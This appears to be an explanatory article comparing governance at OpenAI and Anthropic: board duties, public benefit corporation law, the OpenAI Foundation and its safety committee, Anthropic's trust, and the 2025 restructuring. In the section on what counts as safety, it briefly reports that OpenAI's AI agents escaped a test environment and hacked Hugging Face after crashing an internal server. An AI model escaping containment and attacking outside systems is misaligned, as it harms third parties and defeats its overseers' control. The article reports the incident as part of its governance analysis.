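# Boards and decision procedures at AI developers with a safety mission

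## What a board does and why some AI developers changed it

A board of directors is the group of people with legal authority over a company or nonprofit. Directors hire and can dismiss the chief executive, and they make the decisions that are too big to leave to managers. In most companies they answer to the shareholders, who invested to make a profit. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have changed this arrangement. Each has a public mission, roughly that advanced AI should be safe and benefit humanity, and each has given power over its board to a separate body whose job is to protect that mission. These bodies are the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

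These arrangements interest people outside company law because it is mostly developers, rather than governments, who decide when a powerful AI system is safe to release. In May 2024 TIME reported that many people were asking why novel and largely untested company structures were the main constraint on firms building advanced AI.

### The ordinary company

Shareholders (stockholders, in American usage) elect the directors. The directors choose the chief executive and watch how that person runs the business, and the chief executive hires and manages everyone else. A shareholder who dislikes a product cannot order anyone to withdraw it, but shareholders can vote out the directors and elect others, who may then replace the chief executive.

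In the 2023 post announcing its trust, Anthropic listed the ties between directors and investors. Only stockholders can elect directors, remove them, or sue them for breach of duty, however badly a company's conduct affects other people. Companies also often pay directors in shares, so a director's own wealth moves with the share price. Lawyers have long argued over whether directors may put other people's interests ahead of the stockholders'. Anthropic reasonably leaves that argument aside, because stockholders could still remove a director who did this even if the law allowed it.

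Such a lawsuit concerns a director's fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the organisation and its lawful purpose. Care means reading the papers and asking questions before voting, and loyalty means not using the position for private gain. American courts apply these duties leniently. Under the business judgment rule, a judge presumes that directors acted properly if they informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in the outcome. The judge does not overturn a decision merely because it turned out badly.

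Under the rule, directors of a company with risky products have little to fear from a court if they hold a product back for six more months of testing, provided they can connect the delay to the company's interests. They also have little to fear if they release it after a respectable review and the decision proves wrong. Because the threat of a lawsuit leaves most of the choice to the directors, a good deal depends on who picks them.

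A full board meets only occasionally, so it gives some of its work to committees, small groups of directors who oversee the accounts, executive pay or the search for new directors. Some committees make decisions and others only advise, and you can seldom tell which from the name. When OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, the committee's job was to make recommendations to the full board, and one of its four members was Sam Altman, the chief executive whose projects it would review (OpenAI, 2024). The committee has kept its name, but it now belongs to the Foundation and can require the company to halt a release.

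A company can issue several classes of share with different rights, which lets it separate a claim on profits from a vote. Founders of technology companies have used this for years to sell most of their company while keeping control of it, as newspaper families did before them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, traces Anthropic's design partly to those models. Anthropic has five classes of share and offers only Class A, which carries one vote per share, to the public. A single Class F share, held by a company the seven co-founders set up, has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, enough to outvote all the Class A shares combined, according to *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing.

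### Nonprofits and public benefit corporations

A nonprofit also has a board, but no shareholders. It may earn a large surplus, but it has no owners to pay it to. Its directors owe their duty to the purpose in its founding documents, and they commonly choose their own successors. If they stray from that purpose, the state's attorney general is usually the official with the clearest power to act. The board has no investors seeking a return, but also nobody with a strong private reason to watch it closely, which is a weakness when the directors are complacent or wrong.

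A nonprofit cannot sell shares in itself, so it has to fund itself through gifts, loans and its own earnings. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and added a for-profit company mainly because of this limit.

The public benefit corporation, or PBC, falls between the two forms. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' money, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. Anthropic is a PBC, and OpenAI's for-profit company, OpenAI Group, has been one since October 2025. The form makes it harder for a stockholder to sue directors who put safety ahead of profit, but it does little to make directors put safety first. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that PBC status gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for the public to sue over a neglected mission. Stockholders also elect the directors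 of an ordinary PBC, which Anthropic gave as its reason for adding the trust.

### Money against mission

Training the most capable AI models takes more chips, data centres and electricity than donations will pay for. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the offering raised a record $81.3 billion, and a private sale to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC raised $26 billion more, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But the company had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* adds that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of potential payments under looser arrangements.

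Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion. Four quarters at that rate would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than the company's commitments for the coming year. Its finances were stronger than that comparison suggests, since revenue had grown by 47% in one quarter and the company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. But most of the commitments fall due whether or not Anthropic releases its next model, and growth that fast depends on releasing new models.

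OpenAI faces similar pressure. Before its 2025 restructuring, any profit beyond 100 times an investor's original investment would have gone to the nonprofit. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the restructuring removed this limit for the investors and employees who together own around 47% of the company. Wehner (2026) reports in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026 but had not decided on a date.

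The mission can conflict with making money. Israel described this conflict in terms of time. A developer earns more the longer it has the best model on the market, but its safety researchers grow more confident in a model the longer they test it before launch, so each extra week of testing takes away a week of sales. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes a further warning that the company might delay or abandon opportunities.

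Anthropic argued in a 2023 post that public benefit and commercial success usually go together, because revenue pays for the large models on which useful safety research depends, and a company has to survive to influence its competitors. They conflict only in extreme cases, which Anthropic explained using the economic concept of an externality, a cost that falls on people who never agreed to the deal. Customers and suppliers can bargain over price and terms, but a member of the public who might be harmed by a misused AI model has no contract with its maker and nothing to bargain with. This is a good argument for changing the board, but if the conflict is rare, the new structure will go unused for years, and nobody will learn much about whether it works until it is needed.

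Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 against an offer price of $83, although Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that some investors would discount them because the company is a public benefit corporation. Buyers may like the structure. They may also not expect the directors to use it in ways that cost shareholders much, which would be less reassuring.

### Why good intentions do not settle it

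The public record gives little reason to doubt that Anthropic's founders care about safety. On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The co-founders have also pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens their personal motive to raise the share price, though a higher price would still make the gift larger.

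A sincere person can want revenue for the sake of the mission. If revenue pays for safety research, and if it matters that a careful company stays at the front, then almost any release can seem to serve the mission and any delay can seem to harm safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close and fairly sceptical reading of the October prospectus, finds similar reasoning in the filing. In his reading, Anthropic says that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to speed up its own AI research, and that it will not slow the general pace of development unless the rest of the industry does too. This doesn't strictly contradict Amodei's promise, which concerned confidence in Anthropic's own systems, but it shows how much discretion the promise leaves to whoever judges when that confidence is high enough.

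Investors and staff also influence what a company does, whatever its leaders intend. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman but had to take him back five days later, under pressure from Microsoft, other investors and staff who held valuable equity. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two directors who had voted to dismiss him, later wrote that self-regulation would be unenforceable under such profit incentives "even with the best of intentions", and that governments had to take part.

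Intentions are hard to see from outside. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and one of the LTBT's first trustees, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he asks the rest of the world to judge OpenAI and every other developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This is an unusual request from someone joining the board, and probably the right one.

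Founders whom investors cannot outvote are freer to turn down money, which is a reason to trust them with control. Anthropic, in its filing, calls its co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". But the same votes protect founders when they judge badly, and the founders will eventually leave.

### One release, followed up the chain

Suppose a developer's testers find that its newly trained model can break into well-defended computer networks with little human help. The safeguards block most misuse, but not all. Customers are waiting, and a rival will probably release a similar model within weeks. Who could stop the launch?

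Testers see worrying results before anyone else, and every later safeguard depends on that information being passed up. Testers work under the company's safety framework, the written rules that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards and approvals. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. They can raise an alarm, but they report to managers who report to the chief executive. If managers reword a worrying result as "acceptable with mitigations" before passing it up, the people at the top never learn that they had a decision to make.

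The chief executive can decide alone to hold the model back, but may need someone else's approval to release it. At OpenAI, the SSC can step in. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that has followed the restructuring closely, says the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release. To use that power, the committee must hear about the problem in time and be willing to act.

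If the matter reaches the full board, the directors' duty determines what they may weigh. On safety questions, according to the same group, OpenAI's directors may not consider the stockholders' financial interests at all, while Anthropic's directors must balance those interests against the others. The directors' independence matters as much as the wording of their duty. Transformer reported that OpenAI's two boards, of the Foundation and of the company, were virtually identical after the restructuring. The one exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC and sits only on the Foundation's board. Altman sits on the Foundation's board as well, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But The Standard's *Who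 controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has also used an exemption in Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors.

Whoever appoints the directors has power over the board. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, can replace any of them at any time, and would keep that power through its special Class N share even if it sold its 26% stake in the company. The LTBT elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and can remove those four. It cannot dismiss the chief executive, and its powers in the prospectus work through board seats, so trustees who wanted to stop our imaginary launch would have to persuade the directors or replace them. A company can release a model in an afternoon, so replacing directors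 may take too long. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

The last group is outsiders, which includes regulators, attorneys general, courts, and assessors whom the company lets in. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains that in November 2026 the company began giving four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a place inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment and safeguards, under rules that cover disputes and publication. Such assessors can reveal problems that staff missed or managers played down, but enforcement requires an authority that can impose a penalty or order a halt, and much of what that authority could do would come after the launch.

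### Who holds which power

| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What directors weigh on safety | The mission, without regard to stockholders' money (September 2026) | Stockholders' money, people affected and the public benefit, in balance (November 2026) |
| Electing directors | The Foundation appoints all of them (June 2026) | The LTBT elects four of seven; the founders hold 50.1% of the vote for the rest (November 2026) |
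| Removing directors | The Foundation, at any time (June 2026) | The LTBT, for the four it elects (November 2026) |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The board of OpenAI Group (June 2026) | The board; the LTBT has no direct power to do so (November 2026) |
| Halting a release | Management, the board, or the Foundation's SSC (September 2026) | Management or the board; the LTBT only through the directors it elects (November 2026) |

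## What directors are required to put first

OpenAI's directors have three different legal duties, depending on which board they are sitting on and what they are deciding. On the Foundation's board, they must serve a charitable purpose. On OpenAI Group's board, they must balance that purpose against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of other people, except on safety and security issues, where they may consider only the mission.

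### The nonprofit director

According to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, the certificate of incorporation that created the OpenAI Foundation under state law states that it exists "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" and not for anyone's private gain. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

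Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the OpenAI Foundation's directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the nonprofit, its mission and the public as its beneficiaries. This memorandum and a matching statement from Delaware, together called the restructuring agreements, set the conditions on which the two states let OpenAI restructure in October 2025.

Nonprofit directors can still consider money, but only as a means to the nonprofit's mission. The directors of a charitable hospital may close a ward that loses money in order to keep the other wards open, but not to help a friend who owns the clinic next door.

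Before the restructuring, the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit company also put the charitable mission above everything else. Not For Private Gain pointed this out in May 2025 and warned that directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would have no such duty.

### The PBC director

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are Delaware companies, so Delaware's General Corporation Law applies to them. Section 365 requires directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. It does not rank or weight them. Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability, observes that the board decides how much each interest counts. A board could favor stockholders heavily in one decision and hardly at all in the next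 without breaking the rule.

Section 365 also makes the balance hard to challenge. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This test is close to the business judgment rule. Judges have a further reason to defer to the board, because they would have no standard for correcting a balance they thought was wrong. The legislature set no weights, and there is no common unit for comparing a stockholder's dollar with a small risk to the public.

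Two further provisions protect directors. Owning the company's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. If a director has no conflict, failing to balance interests as required does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the certificate says otherwise. A company can therefore usually shield its directors from paying damages.

Section 367 limits who may sue to enforce the balance. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they can instead own $2 million worth of shares, if that is less. OpenAI was not listed when Ebrahim wrote in early 2026, and he put its value at over $500 billion, so a 2% holding would have cost more than $10 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft each own far more than that, but if the Foundation sued, its directors would be suing a board that most of them also sit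 on. At Anthropic's opening price in November 2026, about 18,000 shares would have met the $2 million threshold.

Anthropic's listing made a lawsuit much easier to bring, but only for stockholders, who seem more likely to complain of too much caution than too little. Members of the public cannot sue under section 365, since directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit. Delaware law requires a PBC to report on its public benefit to its stockholders at least every two years, but not to the public. OpenAI Group, however, must publish an annual report because it agreed to do so in the memorandum.

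### The mission-only rule

Paragraph 3 of the memorandum gives OpenAI Group the same mission as the Foundation. This would do little on its own, since directors would have to balance the mission against two other things. Paragraph 8 goes further by requiring OpenAI Group's certificate to make directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The same rule applies to members of the Foundation's safety committee, the SSC. Delaware News (2025) lists an equivalent condition among the commitments that Delaware's attorney general obtained.

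The memorandum bases this rule on section 141(a) of the Delaware law, under which a board manages the company except as the law or the company's certificate provides otherwise. A company can therefore write special instructions for its board into its certificate. It is less clear how this instruction fits with section 365, which requires PBC directors to balance competing interests and has no exception for safety. An investor challenging a costly delay might rely on section 365, although the instruction would have been plainly stated in the certificate when the investor bought shares.

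### One release under all three duties

Suppose a company has a model ready to launch, and holding it back for three months would cost $2 billion in revenue, treated here as pure profit for simplicity. Testers estimate a 2% chance that criminals would use the model to attack hospital networks and do $50 billion of damage, little of which the company would pay for. Three more months of work would cut that chance to 0.5%. Waiting would therefore reduce the expected damage by $750 million, from $1 billion to $250 million, but cost the company $2 billion.

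Suppose first that a nonprofit with OpenAI's mission owned the model outright. Its directors could count the $2 billion if they meant to spend it on the mission, but they could not count anyone's personal gain. They might reasonably launch the model if they expected the money to prevent more than $750 million of harm elsewhere. The real Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI Group, so its share of the profit would be $520 million. That money would justify the risk only if each dollar of the Foundation's grants did well over a dollar's worth of good.

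The directors of an ordinary PBC would have to weigh the full $2 billion gain to stockholders, the danger to hospitals, and the stated public benefit. They could lawfully launch because the gain exceeds the expected damage, or lawfully wait because the company would take the gain while patients bore the risk. A court would probably accept either decision, but it might object if the directors had never read the testers' estimate, or if one of them stood to receive a private payment on launch day. If the chance of an attack were 40% instead of 2%, the expected damage would be $20 billion, and a launch might look like something nobody of sound judgment would approve. The directors would have wide discretion for probabilities between those two figures.

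Under OpenAI's mission-only rule, the directors would have to ignore the stockholders' $2 billion. The Foundation is also a stockholder, so on a plain reading they would have to ignore the value of its shares too. The case for waiting then looks strong, but the rule does not require them to wait, because benefits to users are part of benefiting humanity. If hospitals could use the model during those three months to repair weaknesses in their networks, and this would prevent $1 billion of damage, the directors could decide that an early launch served the mission better.

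| Consideration | Nonprofit director | PBC director | OpenAI Group director on a safety issue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investors' gain from launching now | May not weigh | Must weigh | May not weigh |
| The same money as a means to the mission | May weigh | May weigh | Unclear |
| Danger to hospitals and patients | Must weigh | Must weigh | Must weigh |
| Benefit to users from an earlier launch | May weigh, if it serves the purpose | Must weigh, where the effect is material | May weigh, as part of the mission |

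The "unclear" entry is probably the most important one in the table. A director might accept that stockholders' returns are irrelevant, but argue that OpenAI needs the $2 billion to pay for safety research or to stay ahead of a less careful rival. OpenAI (2025) used similar reasoning in a letter to California's attorney general, which presented the nonprofit's large shareholding as a source of funds for its mission. If directors may always use this argument, they can still consider the money that paragraph 8 excludes by treating it as funding for the mission.

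Directors could at least record their reasoning. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) urges the attorneys general to require a record, made at the time of each important decision, showing that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) considered only the mission. A director who had to explain in writing how short-term revenue serves the mission might reconsider that argument.

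### What counts as safety and security

The mission-only rule applies to "safety and security issues", which the memorandum does not define. Paragraph 8 extends the rule to everything SSC members do in that role. Paragraph 9 gives the SSC an approval right over company actions "relating to safety and security as described above". The scope of each paragraph therefore depends on the other. The contract that creates the approval right may be more precise, but according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not published it by September 2026.

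Halting the launch of a dangerous model surely falls under the rule. It is harder to say whether the rule covers a board's decision to cut the budget for monitoring models, sign a military contract, or move computing power from safety research to a new product. Not For Private Gain expresses regret that the rule does not expressly cover lobbying, where a company might oppose a safety law because compliance would cost money. Whoever classifies a decision also determines which duty applies to the directors. If managers present the three-month delay in our example as a question of launch timing, the directors may weigh the $2 billion against everything else. If managers present it as a safety question, the directors must ignore the money.

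The mission-only rule also has a gap, because paragraph 8 applies to directors and SSC members but not to other staff. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, three days after the agents crashed an internal server. Not For Private Gain therefore rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule. The incident is good evidence of poor safety practice but weaker evidence of a breach, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which of these decisions reached the directors or SSC members. California sued over the attack in November, alleging a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

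A broad definition of safety would help, but it would bring nearly every decision at an AI developer under the mission-only rule, because even hiring and chip purchases affect safety in some way. OpenAI Group would then be a charity in practice, which is not what its investors paid for. OpenAI can reasonably want a limit, but it has less excuse for keeping that limit secret.

### What "benefits all of humanity" leaves open

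Even a director who considers only the mission has to decide what it means. Its wording does not specify whether everyone must gain or only people on average, how much future generations count, or how much risk is acceptable in exchange for faster medical progress. In our example, directors who agreed on every number could still disagree about whether launching benefits humanity.

The mission as Altman (2026) describes it in *Our principles* could support either launching or waiting. He writes that OpenAI's goal is to put general AI in the hands of as many people as possible, which favours launching. He also writes that the company will err on the side of caution when it is uncertain and relax its limits as evidence comes in, which favours waiting. He defends this flexibility by arguing that AI keeps surprising the people who build it. OpenAI once worried about releasing GPT-2, an early language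 model, and he now considers that worry misplaced. Detailed rules written into the mission at that time would have become outdated.

Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* argued that OpenAI should use the PBC's certificate to spell out what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone. Even a few fixed requirements would help, such as giving full weight to harm to non-customers. Without them, the mission-only rule mostly specifies what directors should leave out of their decisions.

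Anthropic's stated public benefit is "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", as quoted in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a comparison of leading AI companies. This wording makes developing AI part of the benefit, whereas OpenAI could in principle fulfil its mission by helping somebody else build AGI or by persuading everyone to wait. Lévesque doubts that such differences matter much, because she thinks all these companies end up resolving conflicts in favour of financial interest. That is a fair warning against relying on mission statements, but it is too sweeping if she means every conflict. The SSC's chair has testified that the committee formally asked for two models to be delayed.

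### The missing word "safely"

OpenAI's tax filings for 2022 and 2023 described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, released in November 2025, the mission was to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) lists the successive versions. Every version before the 2024 filing mentioned safety, usually as a wish to build or deploy "safe AI technology".

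Ebrahim, who noticed the change, takes it as an explicit sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety. He adds that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety when the mission doesn't mention it. Gioino reports OpenAI's account that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal", and that the company planned to pursue this goal mainly by trying to build safe AGI. OpenAI still lists safety on its website as one of the things the mission requires.

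Legally, the criticism goes too far. The purpose that binds the Foundation's directors is the one in its certificate, and Not For Private Gain quoted that purpose, which does not include "safely", months before the new tax filing came out. Paragraph 3 of the memorandum preserves the certificate's wording. So OpenAI brought a public description into line with its legal purpose without changing any director's duty. Paragraph 8 also does more for safety than the word "safely" in a tax form could.

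Critics point out that a company proud of its safety record could have kept the reference to safety without any disadvantage. The same edit also removed the phrase about being unconstrained by financial return, and OpenAI's explanation that the goal stayed the same does not really address that. The phrase would have been awkward for a company about to raise a great deal of money from investors, which may be why OpenAI removed it.

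### The promise to stop competing

In the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. OpenAI says it fears that the last stage of development could become a race with no time for precautions. The details would be settled case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

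Under paragraph 4 of the memorandum, OpenAI Group must publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use to carry out the mission. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this a key concession. But the promise isn't legally binding because it isn't in the company's certificate, as Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement explains. Not For Private Gain values the promise mainly as a guide to what the mission means, since it shows that the mission might sometimes require OpenAI to stop competing.

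OpenAI's commitment to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI, and to help it instead, would be very difficult to apply. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each believed that they had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. Neither would clearly be ahead, and each could conclude that the other ought to stop. Developers also keep their progress secret, so OpenAI might not learn a rival's chances until it was too late. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether the rival was safety-conscious enough to deserve its help.

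Anthropic is the obvious candidate, but its relations with OpenAI are poor. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, a Reuters investigation, reports that when OpenAI learned in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, Altman told staff to speed up a competing product. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. Nobody was close to AGI, so this didn't break the promise, but a company that competes this way would find it hard to hand its work to the same rival.

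Directors would also have to decide which duty applied. The promise appears in the Charter under the heading "Long-term safety", so a director could treat stopping as a safety issue and ignore the enormous loss to stockholders. Another director could treat stopping as a decision to leave the market and insist on balancing that loss against other interests. The second director could also quote the Charter's next principle, that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities".

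Competition law is another obstacle. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September 2026, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down AI and basing the complaint on their public statements. The allegation is unproven. OpenAI could also stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without some kind of agreement.

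OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the promise and the cap on investors' returns as features of a structure meant to produce a good outcome. OpenAI has since removed the cap. The Charter was still on its website in September 2026 with the promise in it, but Altman's principles of April 2026 do not repeat it. He expects instead that there will be periods when OpenAI needs to collaborate with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further. This may be more realistic than handing everything to a rival, but it commits OpenAI to much less. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the promise still stands and to describe how it has prepared to keep it.

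## OpenAI: a nonprofit that appoints the company's board

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and has reorganised twice since. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary and offered investors a share of its profits, but kept full control of the business. In October 2025 the nonprofit gave up most of that control and its right to the very largest profits, and received an ordinary shareholding. The nonprofit, which then took the name OpenAI Foundation, still appoints every director of the company, OpenAI Group.

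### The capped-profit company

The original OpenAI had no shareholders. Its board ran the research, and anything the organisation earned had to serve its mission. The 2019 subsidiary could take investors' money, but the nonprofit's directors remained responsible for managing the entire business. Not For Private Gain calls this "management-level" control. The directors could decide on a budget or a product launch themselves, without having to work through a second board.

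Investors accepted caps on their returns, and any returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit also kept the rights to AGI, so Microsoft, the largest investor, had rights to OpenAI's technology but not to AGI. If OpenAI had built AGI, the directors could therefore have declined to sell it if they thought that would serve humanity better.

### The fight over the restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*. The company said it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". A public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business. The nonprofit would own shares in it, hire staff and pay for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

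Not For Private Gain, a coalition that includes a former OpenAI employee and two advocacy organisations, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in April 2025 to oppose the plan. Under it, the nonprofit would have had no more say over the company than any other minority stockholder. The attorneys general, who supervise charities, would also have lost their authority over the business, because a charity that no longer controlled OpenAI could not be held responsible for its conduct. That same month, a group of nonprofits led by the San Francisco Foundation complained that OpenAI "has failed to protect its charitable assets", according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*.

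On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped the central part of the plan and said the nonprofit would control the new PBC. The caps on investors' returns would still be removed. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had been reviewing the proposal since October 2024 with outside lawyers and her own financial adviser. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. OpenAI also said it had consulted both offices before the announcement. The two officials probably succeeded because either could have sued, and few investors would put billions of dollars into a structure that a court might undo.

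OpenAI then spent months negotiating terms. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to the restructuring, subject to the conditions in the restructuring agreements, but they never endorsed it. California signed its memorandum on 27 October 2025, and Delaware issued its statement the next day.

The attorneys general secured the Foundation's power over the company's board and the mission-only rule for safety decisions, and they kept the SSC inside the Foundation. They also required the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, whatever access to research, models and staff it reasonably needs. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. This is a strong right, because a body that oversees a company usually depends on that company for information.

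OpenAI defended the result in *Built to benefit everyone* as "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Not For Private Gain judged it a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but still contrary to the charitable mission. The group's mixed verdict seems right. The attorneys general won back much of what OpenAI had proposed to take from the nonprofit, but the nonprofit still ended up with less control than it had before OpenAI proposed any changes.

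| Stage | Who controls the business | The nonprofit's claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 nonprofit | The nonprofit's board, directly | Everything, as there are no owners |
| 2019 capped-profit subsidiary | The nonprofit's board, which manages the subsidiary | About 2% of the equity, according to 2023 press reports, and all profits above the caps |
| December 2024 plan, later dropped | The PBC's own board | Shares reportedly worth $30 billion, or roughly 9% to 19% of the company |
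| October 2025 restructuring | The PBC's board, which the Foundation appoints; the Foundation also has a say on safety and on six listed company actions | 26% of the equity, and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold |

The nonprofit also lost its reserved power over AGI. Microsoft's rights now include AGI, so the Foundation can keep AGI off the market only through the SSC or through the directors it appoints.

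### What the nonprofit gained and gave up in money

OpenAI defends the new structure largely by pointing to the Foundation's wealth. It said in 2025 that the stake would make the nonprofit "one of the most well-resourced philanthropic organizations in the world". This argument has some merit. The nonprofit had entered 2025 with only about $14 million on hand, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). A foundation can sell ordinary shares and spend the money this year, but a right to profits above a cap pays nothing until investors have collected everything below it, which might take decades or never happen.

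Whether the exchange was good for the nonprofit depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the old caps, so suppose they would have taken effect once the company had paid out $1 trillion in total, and the nonprofit's ordinary stake was 2% until then. If OpenAI paid out $500 billion over its lifetime, the nonprofit would have received $10 billion under the old terms and would receive $130 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $4 trillion under the old terms and would receive $1.3 trillion under the new ones. The nonprofit would receive the same amount under both if payouts totaled about $1.3 trillion.

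So the nonprofit is better off unless OpenAI becomes extraordinarily profitable, but the caps were meant for that case, in which AGI brings one company a large part of the world's income. Transformer reported Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares, because it was giving up a claim that could be worth trillions.

OpenAI's answer is the warrant, a contract that entitles the Foundation to further shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The Foundation receives more shares the further the price exceeds that mark. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the lost claim this restores, because OpenAI has not published the full terms. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the tenfold target will tempt the Foundation to favour speed over caution. But OpenAI explains that the number of shares depends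 on the price when the warrant expires, around 2040. A six-month delay to a model in 2026 would probably make little difference by then. The Foundation's existing shares create a more immediate temptation, because their value can fall at any time.

The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring. The latest official valuation is in the tax filing that the press reported in December 2026. The filing put the equity at about $140.2 billion on 31 December 2025 and the rights to further shares at another $26.8 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) put the stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026.

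The Foundation's stake has probably fallen below the 26% it held at closing. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, according to *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). At that price, 26% would be worth about $222 billion. If the stake is worth roughly $200 billion, the Foundation owns closer to 23%, which would make sense after a round in which OpenAI sold new shares. This is only an estimate, and OpenAI's own account of its structure gives only the figure at closing.

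OpenAI's proposal to give the US government 5% of the company could reduce the Foundation's stake again. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not explained whether it would issue new shares or transfer existing ones, possibly the Foundation's. If they came from the Foundation, a charity would be giving up shares to improve the company's relations with the government.

### The Class N share

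The Foundation's control comes from a different kind of share, Class N common stock, which only the Foundation holds. Paragraph 2 of the California memorandum gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors as long as the Foundation holds this stock. The Foundation's board can also remove them.

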